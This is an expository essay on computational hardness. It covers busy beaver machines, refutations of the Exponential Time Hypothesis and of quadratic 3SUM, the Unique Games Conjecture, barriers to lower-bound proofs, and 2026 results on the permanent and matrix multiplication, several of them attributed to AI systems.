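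The deciders failed on thirteen machines, and contributors worked out a separate proof for each. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) solves one of the two that the group considered hardest. The other, Skelet #1, starts repeating itself only after more than 10^51 steps, which would take over 10^25 years to simulate directly at 10^18 steps a second. Shawn Ligocki and Pavel Kropitz reached that point by finding rules that skip enormous numbers of steps at once. A contributor known as mxdys then assembled the whole argument in the proof checker Coq, now called Rocq.

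Skipping steps matters even more for machines with six states. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The number 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below it. The full number is a tower of 10s whose height is another such tower, and that second tower has height 10↑↑8. No computer could simulate every step of the run, but mxdys proved that the machine stops, which shows that a computation too long to run can still have a short proof of how it ends.

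### Antihydra

The six-state machine Antihydra, which contributors found in June 2024, has behaved very differently. In effect it starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681, 1021, ...

Antihydra stops if its sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd terms as even ones. Of the first twelve terms, eight are even and four are odd. If each later term's parity were decided by a fair coin toss, the chance of Antihydra ever stopping would be about 1 in 500. After a million terms split about evenly between odd and even, the chance would be less than 1 in 10^100,000. Antihydra therefore almost certainly runs forever, but nobody can prove it, because nobody knows how to control the pattern of odd and even terms in a sequence like this. Determining BB(6) requires settling whether Antihydra stops.

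Contributors call a machine like this a cryptid, and they have found cryptids in other systems too. The March 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, reports that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 helped with a tentative proof that the busy beaver value for FRACTRAN programs of size 21 is 31,957,632. A cryptid called Fenrir already appears at size 22.

The list of unsettled six-state machines is shrinking, though. It contained 1,416 machines in November 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025). The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records a fall from 964 to 797 during that month and cites the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor. Some of these machines were therefore unsettled only because not enough effort had gone into them.

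### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Proving that some larger machines never stop requires new axioms. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is the usual foundation of mathematics. A programmer can design a machine that checks every possible proof in ZF and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so ZF can't prove that the machine runs forever.

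In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle, assuming a somewhat stronger theory is consistent. It had 7,918 states according to Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. Others have since found much smaller ones, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
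| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

ZF therefore can't prove the value of BB(215). If it could, it could also prove that the 215-state machine is still running after that many steps, and hence that ZF is consistent. ZF can prove the value of BB(5), so it first fails somewhere between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that this point is at most 20. He writes in the comments on his *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the size of the six-state record should lower his earlier guesses about where independence begins.

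Whether a machine can be proved never to stop depends on the axioms. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports that in November 2026 a contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that stops if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. This doesn't improve on the record for ZF, because ZF can prove that the machine never stops.

### How much long resistance shows

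No method so far has settled the Collatz conjecture or Antihydra. Problems that were solved after staying open for a long time offer one way to test whether such a record implies that a problem has no short answer.

In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, listed 43 five-state machines that he couldn't settle. His list is a good test of whether failed attempts mean that a machine has no manageable proof, because he drew it up before anyone knew which machines were tractable. By 2024, the proof of BB(5) had settled all 43, so it would have been wrong to conclude that any of them had no manageable proof. They include Skelet #17, which Xu settled in a single paper after every earlier attempt to classify it had failed.

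More famous problems have been resolved in the same way. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the prompt as a straightforward query to a chatbot, and Quanta Magazine notes that the model used ideas from a distant area of mathematics. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for eighty years. The answer wasn't especially long, but they had mostly been looking elsewhere.

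The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was also disproved in 2026, when an AI system found a counterexample. The conjecture was that if polynomial formulas move points so that the Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can undo the move. Calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the formulas send to the same place is enough to check a counterexample. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg cautions that finding a counterexample isn't nearly as big an achievement as proving the conjecture would have been.

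His caution matters because a counterexample is a finite object that someone can find by chance. If the Collatz conjecture is true, or if Antihydra runs forever, no such object exists, and settling the question requires an argument that covers infinitely many steps. People sometimes find such arguments after a long wait, as Xu did for Skelet #17.

Solved problems are also a biased sample, because they can't include any problem that has no short answer. Conway argued in 2013 that some simple Collatz-type statements may be true without having any proof. They would be true only because failure is extremely improbable, with no underlying pattern that a proof could use. The coin-toss calculation for Antihydra is consistent with this possibility, but it would give the same result if a proof existed. Nobody has shown that ZF can't settle whether Antihydra halts, and every machine in the table of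 independent machines was designed to be independent.

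## Hardness assumptions and the algorithms that refuted them

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how much computation it takes to find a proof. He imagined a machine that takes a logical formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof of at most n symbols. He asked how fast φ(n), the number of steps the best such machine needs in the worst case, grows with n. Trying every string of n symbols takes exponentially many steps, but Gödel could show only that φ(n) is at least a constant times n. If φ(n) grew no faster than n or n^2, he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, because they could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

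If we allow any fixed power of n instead of n^2, Gödel's question is equivalent to P versus NP. If P = NP, proofs can be found in polynomial time. Conversely, a polynomial-time method for finding proofs would solve SAT, and with it every problem in NP, because whenever a formula is satisfiable, the statement "some setting of the variables satisfies this formula" has a short proof that consists of the setting and a check of each clause.

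Gödel also wondered how far mathematicians could improve on exhaustive search in general, and gave testing whether a number is prime as an example. That problem turned out to have a polynomial-time algorithm, but whether SAT has one is still open.

### From a missing shortcut to an assumption

A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that SAT takes exponential time, because SAT could still have an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps. That is more than polynomial, but for n = 1,000 it is about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^301 for 2^n. To claim that exponential search is necessary, theorists needed a hardness assumption. This is an unproved statement that a problem has no fast algorithm, which they use to derive the hardness of other problems.

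In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recount in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. This is the assumption that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^a) steps for any fixed a below 1. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that, for some fixed c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. An algorithm from 1985 takes about 1.618^n steps, or 2^(0.69n). If ETH were true, better algorithms could lower the 0.69, but never below c. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, c also gets as close to 1 as you like when clauses may contain more variables, so exhaustive search is almost the best possible method.

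Theorists then derived conditional lower bounds, which depend on the assumption, by translating one problem into another. For example, a quick procedure turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into a map of about s^2 towns with no crossing roads. The map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once if and only if the formula is satisfiable. An algorithm that found such trips on maps of n towns, with a running time whose exponent grew more slowly than √n, would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. Brunner and colleagues put the number of lower bounds based on ETH at hundreds, if not thousands.

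Similar assumptions concern problems that computers solve every day. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves inwards from both ends to find two others that cancel it, which takes about n^2 steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook method checks, for each point in turn, whether a detour through it shortens the route between each of the n^2 pairs, which takes about n^3 steps. Decades of work had improved these methods only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n, and theorists assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

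### A faster algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths

In early October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP to 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Anthropic's AI model Claude had found the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it.

Both problems translate into computing some of the entries of a matrix product. Suppose one matrix has N rows and only D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns. Their product has N^2 entries, each a sum of D terms, but we need only about one in every √D of them. Computing those one by one takes about N^2 × √D steps. Fast matrix multiplication computes the whole product, including the unneeded entries, in a little more than N^2 steps. The new algorithm takes about N^2/D^0.063 steps, which is less than the time needed to write the whole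 product down.

The new algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Like other fast methods, Coppersmith's splits the matrices into blocks, combines the blocks in a way that saves multiplications, and repeats this on smaller and smaller blocks. The new algorithm skips every branch of this process that contributes only to unwanted entries. This works because the wanted entries in Coppersmith's method share most of the multiplications they need, so a limited set of multiplications is enough to compute them all. Skipping branches can otherwise save very little, because fast methods mix many entries together in each multiplication. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried it on other matrix methods without success.

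*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler algorithm for 3SUM in about five pages. In binary, 18 is 10010 and 9 is 01001. They never have a 1 in the same position, so adding them needs no carrying, and the sum, 11011 or 27, has a 1 wherever either number does. Two numbers like this add up to a third exactly when the positions of their 1s, taken together, are the positions of the 1s in the third. The algorithm can therefore use an old technique that answers many questions about sets at once by reusing partial results. Most pairs need carrying, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random many times, until any solution is likely to have appeared at least once without carries.

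The same approach gives faster algorithms for finding five, seven or any larger odd number of values that add up to zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed these problems as open six weeks earlier.

Whether a conditional lower bound was refuted or only lost its support depends on which way the translations run. Some problems, such as finding the second-shortest route between two points, translate into all-pairs shortest paths and back again, so they now have faster algorithms too. For others, such as deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a line, theorists could only translate 3SUM into the problem. A faster 3SUM algorithm doesn't help with the three-points problem, but it removes the reason for believing that about n^2 steps are necessary.

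### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. Each refutation is an algorithm found by an internal AI model. Both algorithms count all the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. For a formula with n variables, they take at most about 2^(C n log log n / √log n) steps for some constant C. Because log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the running time is 2^o(n), meaning that for any c above zero, the algorithms take fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. A 2^o(n) bound also holds for clauses of any fixed length, so the strong form of ETH is false as well.

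Lean has checked versions of both proofs. 许 (2026) reports in Chinese, in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, that Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves helped review OpenAI's proof and that Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that there was a simpler refutation by 28 November.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. It has three variables, each 0 or 1, and two clauses, "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x3". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses. If the clauses shared no variables, we could count the solutions of each separately and multiply, but both contain x2.

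The method replaces x2 in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) times x2 plus T times x3. At T = 0 this is the original problem. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "x3 or x3", so the problem splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, for a count of 3 × 1 = 3. For any T, the count is 5 − 2T. Because this is a straight line, its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the original count of 5 at T = 0.

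With many variables, the curve is a polynomial of higher degree. The algorithm evaluates it at several values of T where the problem nearly splits into small groups, and uses the curve's rates of change at those values to reconstruct its value at T = 0. Smaller groups take less computation to count, but the algorithm needs more information about how each relates to the others. With fewer values of T, it also needs more rates of change. OpenAI's proof balances these requirements so that the total computation stays below 2^(cn) for any c, once n is large enough.

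*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm works. The algorithm turns a 3-SAT formula into a network of K points, with a string of unknown bits on the link between every two points. The two points on each link must agree on its string. The algorithm rewrites these requirements as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, then merges groups of points and repeats the process on the merged network.

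Each level of repetition turns a method for K points into one for K^2 points and divides the exponent of the running time per unknown bit by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit is roughly 1/√log K, which explains the square root in the bound.

### Which lower bounds survived

Some problems could be solved faster straight away. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two linked, which can now be done in 2^o(n) steps. But it notes that the refutation isn't known to help when the points have to form a connected set. The natural way to express that condition takes about n log n variables, which makes the new bound worse than 2^n.

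Other results lost their support but were not disproved. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that finding the fewest edits needed to turn one text of length n into another takes about n^2 steps, unless the strong form of ETH is false. We now know that it is false, so their argument no longer supports the bound, but a faster SAT algorithm doesn't give us a faster way to compare texts.

Brunner and colleagues show that most bounds based on ETH need only a small change. The Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990 is consistent with the new algorithms, because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds any power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. If that hypothesis is true, no algorithm can find the round trips described above in 2^(n^0.49) steps. ETH had implied a limit closer to 2^√n.

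The older hypothesis is too coarse to recover every bound. In one problem, we must choose one point from each of k rows of k points so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. There are k^k choices, or 2^(k log k), and under ETH no algorithm could do much better than checking them all. The Satisfiability Hypothesis can't recover this bound because it can't distinguish k log k from k in an exponent. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Stefan Szeider to keep the bound as a separate assumption.

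### When the new algorithms beat exhaustive search

The bound 2^(C n log log n / √log n) is smaller than the 2^n of exhaustive search when C log log n < √log n. If C = 1, logarithms are base 2, and L = log n, this condition becomes log L < √L. Both sides equal 4 at L = 16, so the bound falls below 2^n once n exceeds 2^16, or 65,536 variables.

At 65,536 variables, exhaustive search takes 2^65,536 steps. A century of search at 10^18 checks a second is only enough for 91 variables. The new bound is still about 2^(0.97n) at a million variables, and it doesn't improve on the 1985 algorithm until there are about 2^85 variables.

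The crossing point moves out very quickly as C grows, because L has to grow somewhat faster than C^2 and the number of variables is 2^L. With C = 2, log L has to be smaller than half of √L. The two are equal when L = 256, so the crossing is at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. With C = 10, it is at about 2^20,500. The base of the logarithm also matters. With natural logarithms and C = 1, the formula is below 2^n for every n above 2.72, so we can't conclude anything about real inputs from the formula alone.

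In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note posted the day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider used the algorithm's settings to work out how large a formula must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The main algorithm in OpenAI's paper tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables. The better one, in an appendix, does the same until there are at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81.

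Even past that point, the algorithm may not be faster. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the appendix for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. The running time that the proof guarantees stays above 2^n until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

Anthropic's algorithm also improves on earlier ones only for inputs too large to occur in practice. Majdoddin compared its bound with those of the best earlier algorithms and estimated that, on general 3-SAT, it is better only beyond about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, a threshold he then lowered to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). For the easier case of one clause per variable, he lowered the threshold from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

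Better constants won't be enough, because the exponent falls so slowly as K grows. Majdoddin estimates that beating the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT requires an exponent per bit of around 1/10,000. If the exponent is 1/√log K, then log K has to be about 10^8, so the network needs about 2^(10^8) points. He also proved that the exponent can't fall below 1/log K for a class of methods that includes Anthropic's. He estimates that no method in that class can help with general 3-SAT on fewer than about 2^6000 variables, however good its constants are.

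The speedup for 3SUM is also tiny. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n^2, and it doesn't fall to half of n^2 until n reaches about 2^1250. This comparison leaves out the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

### What the refutations imply for claims of fixed cost

These results weaken the argument that a problem must require a certain amount of computation because people have long failed to solve it with less. Theorists had relied on these assumptions for decades, and AI systems refuted them all within a month. The tools for the 3SUM algorithm had been in print since 1982, and two leading experts had tried something close to it.

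Attempts to prove that exhaustive search is necessary can also go wrong by overlooking methods nobody has thought of. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) argues that a published paper's supposed proof fails in this way because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

But the new SAT algorithms don't help anyone planning a search today. If a project needs to check 2^100 assignments in September 2026 and has no other way to use the structure of its problem, it is reasonable to say that computation is a bottleneck for now, but not that it always will be.

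Theoretical algorithms sometimes lead to practical ones. The first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, from 1979, was too slow to be useful, but a different one from 1984 led to methods that industry still uses. Majdoddin's result suggests that a practical successor to Anthropic's algorithm would also need a substantially different idea.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

In the same month, an AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous hardness conjecture that Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof was part of OpenAI's release of 6 October and has a Lean certificate. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for many years but could not read the paper without AI help.

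In a unique game, every point in a network gets one of a fixed set of labels. Each link has a rule that matches every label at one end with exactly one label at the other, and the aim is to choose labels that satisfy as many rules as possible. For example, if there are two labels and linked points must have different ones, any labeling of a triangle satisfies at most two of its three rules.

We can easily tell whether some labelling satisfies every link by trying every label for one point in each connected part of the network, because the rules then determine all the other labels. This method doesn't work when a few links have to fail. The conjecture was that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell networks where at least 99% of the links can be satisfied from networks where at most 1% can, and likewise for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.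 According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the best earlier evidence was a similar theorem with 50% in place of 99%.

The new proof, as *What the Machine Invented* (2026) explains, translates 3-SAT formulas into networks in polynomial time. If a formula is satisfiable, almost every link in its network can be satisfied, and if it is not, almost none can. A polynomial-time algorithm that told the two kinds of network apart would therefore solve 3-SAT, and P would equal NP.

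The theorem also limits approximate answers to other problems, such as dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995 always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

This hardness result assumes P ≠ NP, which is still unproved, and it does not imply that exhaustive search is necessary. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer gave an algorithm for unique games that takes about 2^(n^c) steps, where c gets closer to zero as the share of links that must fail gets smaller. Their algorithm is consistent with the new theorem because the translation from 3-SAT can produce networks much larger than the original formula.

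## Proving that no shortcut exists

The Unique Games theorem still assumes that P ≠ NP. Showing without any assumption that a problem has no shortcut requires proving a lower bound, which is difficult because the proof must rule out every possible algorithm. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that the field lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds and therefore relied on hardness assumptions.

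A simple counting argument proves that hard problems exist. A Boolean circuit computes a yes-or-no function of its input bits using gates, each of which combines two earlier values with an operation such as "and" or "or". There are 2^20 possible inputs of 20 bits, and a function can give either answer on each, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. In a circuit of 30,000 gates, each gate has 16 possible operations and about 30,000 choices for each of its two inputs, so there are fewer than 2^1,013,000 such circuits. Almost every function of 20 bits therefore needs more than 30,000 gates.

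This count doesn't identify any particular hard function, though. For four decades, the best lower bound for any explicitly described function of n bits stayed near 3n gates. For 3-SAT, *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives a bound of about 2.4n. Proving P ≠ NP this way would require a lower bound for SAT that grows faster than every fixed power of n.

### Three barriers

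Theorists have also proved that several families of techniques can't settle P versus NP.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay examined diagonalization, the technique behind the time hierarchy theorem. The theorem's proof relies only on running programs and reversing their answers, not on how the programs work. It therefore still holds if every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question of some fixed kind in one step. Theorists say such a proof relativizes.

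Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. The first answers any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory. Exhaustive search takes a long time but little memory, because the computer can erase each candidate before trying the next. One question to this oracle can therefore replace the whole search.

The second oracle has a list with at most one string of each length, and it answers only whether a given string is on the list. Deciding whether the list has a string of length n is an NP problem, since the string is a certificate. But a polynomial-time program can try only a tiny fraction of the 2^n strings. For each program in turn, Baker, Gill and Solovay could choose a length and either put no string of that length on the list or add one that the program never tries, whichever made the program's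 answer wrong.

P = NP holds relative to one oracle and fails relative to another. A relativizing proof would hold with every oracle, so a proof of P ≠ NP would contradict the first case and a proof of P = NP would contradict the second. Therefore, no relativizing proof can settle the question.

Another way to prove a lower bound is to find a property that no function with a small circuit has, and show that the function of interest has it. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that the properties in most such proofs met two more conditions. A computer could test a function for the property in time polynomial in the size of its full table of answers, and a sizeable share of all functions had the property. Razborov and Rudich called these proofs natural.

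Cryptographers believe that certain families of small circuits are pseudorandom, meaning that no fast test can distinguish a randomly picked circuit's table of answers from a table of coin tosses. But the property used in a natural proof would provide such a test, because many random tables have it and no small circuit's table does. If the cryptographers are right, no natural proof can show that SAT needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

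The third barrier concerns proofs that turn logic into algebra, which theorists used around 1990 to get results that don't relativize. These proofs replace "x and y" with xy, "not x" with 1 − x, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. A formula then becomes a polynomial, which theorists can evaluate at numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, "x or y" is −1 when x = 2 and y = 3. Such values have no logical meaning, but by using them, a few random tests can catch errors in enormous calculations.

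In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that these proofs still work when programs can consult an oracle and a polynomial that extends the oracle's answers to other numbers. They called this property algebrization and showed that proofs with it can't settle P versus NP in either direction, so adding this kind of algebra to diagonalization isn't enough.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), Fortnow advised anyone working on P versus NP in June 2026 to start with a much easier problem, proving that no algorithm solves SAT in about n^2 steps, and said they would fail at that too.

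### Chaitin's theorem

The three barriers restrict techniques. In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved that for some claims of incompressibility, no technique at all is enough.

Chaitin defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. For most strings, that program is not much shorter than the string itself. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can be compressed by more than ten bits.

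Chaitin's theorem applies to any consistent axioms that a computer can list and that can handle basic arithmetic. For such axioms, there is a number L such that they never prove that any particular string has complexity above L. The proof uses a program that searches all possible proofs, in order, for one showing that some string has complexity above L, and prints the first such string. The program consists of a fixed part, which includes the axioms, and the binary digits of L.

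Suppose the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and L is 10,020, which has 14 binary digits. The program is then 10,014 bits long. If the search succeeded, the program would print a string that the axioms prove no program of 10,020 bits or fewer can print. Because the run would be a finite calculation, the axioms could also prove that this program prints the string, which is a contradiction. Consistent axioms therefore cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 10,020, although nearly every string of a million bits has a complexity far above that.

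This result doesn't carry over directly to claims that a problem has no shortcut, because Chaitin's complexity ignores running time. Proving that no short program ever prints a given string means dealing with programs that might run forever. With a limit of a million steps, one can run every short program for that long, which could take extremely long but is a finite check. The time hierarchy theorem also proves that some problems have no shortcut, so such proofs can't be impossible in general.

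### Whether P versus NP could be independent

The usual axioms may be unable to settle P versus NP. P ≠ NP means that for every program and every polynomial time limit, there is a formula whose satisfiability the program fails to decide correctly within the limit. If P = NP, some program succeeds on every formula within some such limit, but running it on finitely many formulas can't confirm that. So the argument about Goldbach's conjecture doesn't apply, and a proof of independence wouldn't show whether P equals NP.

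In 1976, Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft showed how to construct a related question that is independent of ZF. The question is whether P equals NP for programs that can consult a particular oracle, C. Before answering the xth possible question, C checks the first x possible proofs in ZF. If one of them proves that P equals NP for these programs, C switches to copying the Baker–Gill–Solovay oracle that makes P and NP different. If one proves that they differ, C switches to copying the oracle that makes them equal. Otherwise, C answers "no".

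Any proof in ZF about C would therefore make its own conclusion false, so if ZF is consistent it contains no such proof. C then always answers "no", which makes it useless, so the P versus NP question with C has the same answer as the original. ZF can't settle the version with C because it can't prove that C is useless. This doesn't show that the original question is independent of ZF.

In the early 1990s, Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi found a reason to doubt that known methods could show P ≠ NP to be independent of Peano arithmetic. If P ≠ NP, every fast program for SAT fails on some formula. Suppose there is a reasonable limit on how far one has to search to find a failure. Then "every fast program fails within this limit" is, like Goldbach's conjecture, a statement that a finite check could refute if it were false. An independence proof by the known methods would still hold if all true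 statements of that kind were added to the axioms. But with this statement added, the axioms would prove P ≠ NP, so no such independence proof could exist. The known methods could therefore succeed only if failures were so rare that SAT had an almost polynomial-time algorithm for infinitely many input lengths.

Definite unprovability results exist for much weaker axioms. Cook's theory PV roughly covers reasoning that uses only concepts a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Jan Krajíček and Igor Oliveira proved in 2017 that, for every k, there is a problem in P for which PV can't prove that circuits of size n^k are enough. In 2021, Ján Pich and Rahul Santhanam proved that PV can't prove certain very strong lower bounds for any problem in NP.

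Lu, Santhanam and Tzameret show that a limited proof system called AC0[p]-Frege has no short proof of a statement that certain lower bounds are themselves hard to prove. These systems are all far weaker than ZF, so a statement they can't prove may still have an ordinary mathematical proof.

Claims about inputs of a fixed size also can't be independent of the axioms, because they can be settled by a finite check. For example, testing every million-gate circuit on every 1,000-bit formula would determine whether one of those circuits correctly decides SAT for all those formulas, although nobody could carry out such a search.

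### The permanent

In November 2026, AI systems proved lower bounds for several problems that mathematicians had studied for decades. The best known is about the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine one product for every way to pick one entry from each row and column, but the permanent adds all the products while the determinant subtracts half of them.

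If each entry in a matrix is 1 when a worker can do a job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. With 30 workers, there are about 2.7 × 10^32 products to add up. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so the method students use to solve linear equations can compute a determinant of the same size in about 9,000 multiplications. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps for n workers, or about a billion for 30.

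In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits. These circuits add and multiply variables and constants, and can reuse intermediate results. VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that have polynomial-size circuits. VNP consists of sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that in most number systems the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so Valiant's conjecture amounts to VP ≠ VNP.

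Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs on 23 November, less than four hours apart. Anthropic's has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), while OpenAI's has 30 pages and 440,000 lines. Anthropic showed that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix requires circuits of size at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where Ω hides a constant factor. OpenAI proved the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. In August, OpenAI had proved a bound of about n^2 log log n, barely more than the number of entries in the matrix.

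If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, Anthropic's bound is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The exponent grows with n, so the bound eventually exceeds any polynomial, but the exponent doesn't reach 3 until n is about 134 million, or 10 until n is 2^1000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a much faster method for tables of practical size.

In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A proof of VP ≠ VNP for those systems has to use a different polynomial.

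Fortnow describes Anthropic's proof as splitting into two cases, one that compares ranks (the number of independent rows in a table of numbers) and one that uses diagonalization. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that diagonalization should be how the two proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. A natural proof relies on a property that many functions share, while diagonalization constructs a particular function that disagrees with every small circuit. He can't yet explain why an algebraic version of the relativization barrier doesn't stop the proofs.

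VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP, because a program that works on bits may be able to do things that an algebraic circuit can't. Fortnow illustrates the difference with the problem of deciding whether a circuit ever gives a nonzero output. For Boolean circuits, this is NP-complete. For the algebraic circuits in VP, we can test this by substituting random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply its direct Boolean counterpart either, and Fortnow adds that even that counterpart would be weaker than a proof that NP problems need circuits of more than polynomial size.

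### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices computes each of the n^2 entries of the product separately, with n multiplications per entry, or n^3 in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks of a larger matrix, and to blocks within those blocks, reduces the total to about n^2.81. Theorists write ω for the lowest exponent that algorithms can approach. It can't be below 2, because the product has n^2 entries. Chris Umans says he wants the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful" (*Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal*, Quanta Magazine, 2021).

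By August 2026 the best known exponent for matrix multiplication was about 2.371. OpenAI brought it below 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes several later proofs of the October result by human researchers. One group also showed that this kind of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4, leaving open whether another kind could.

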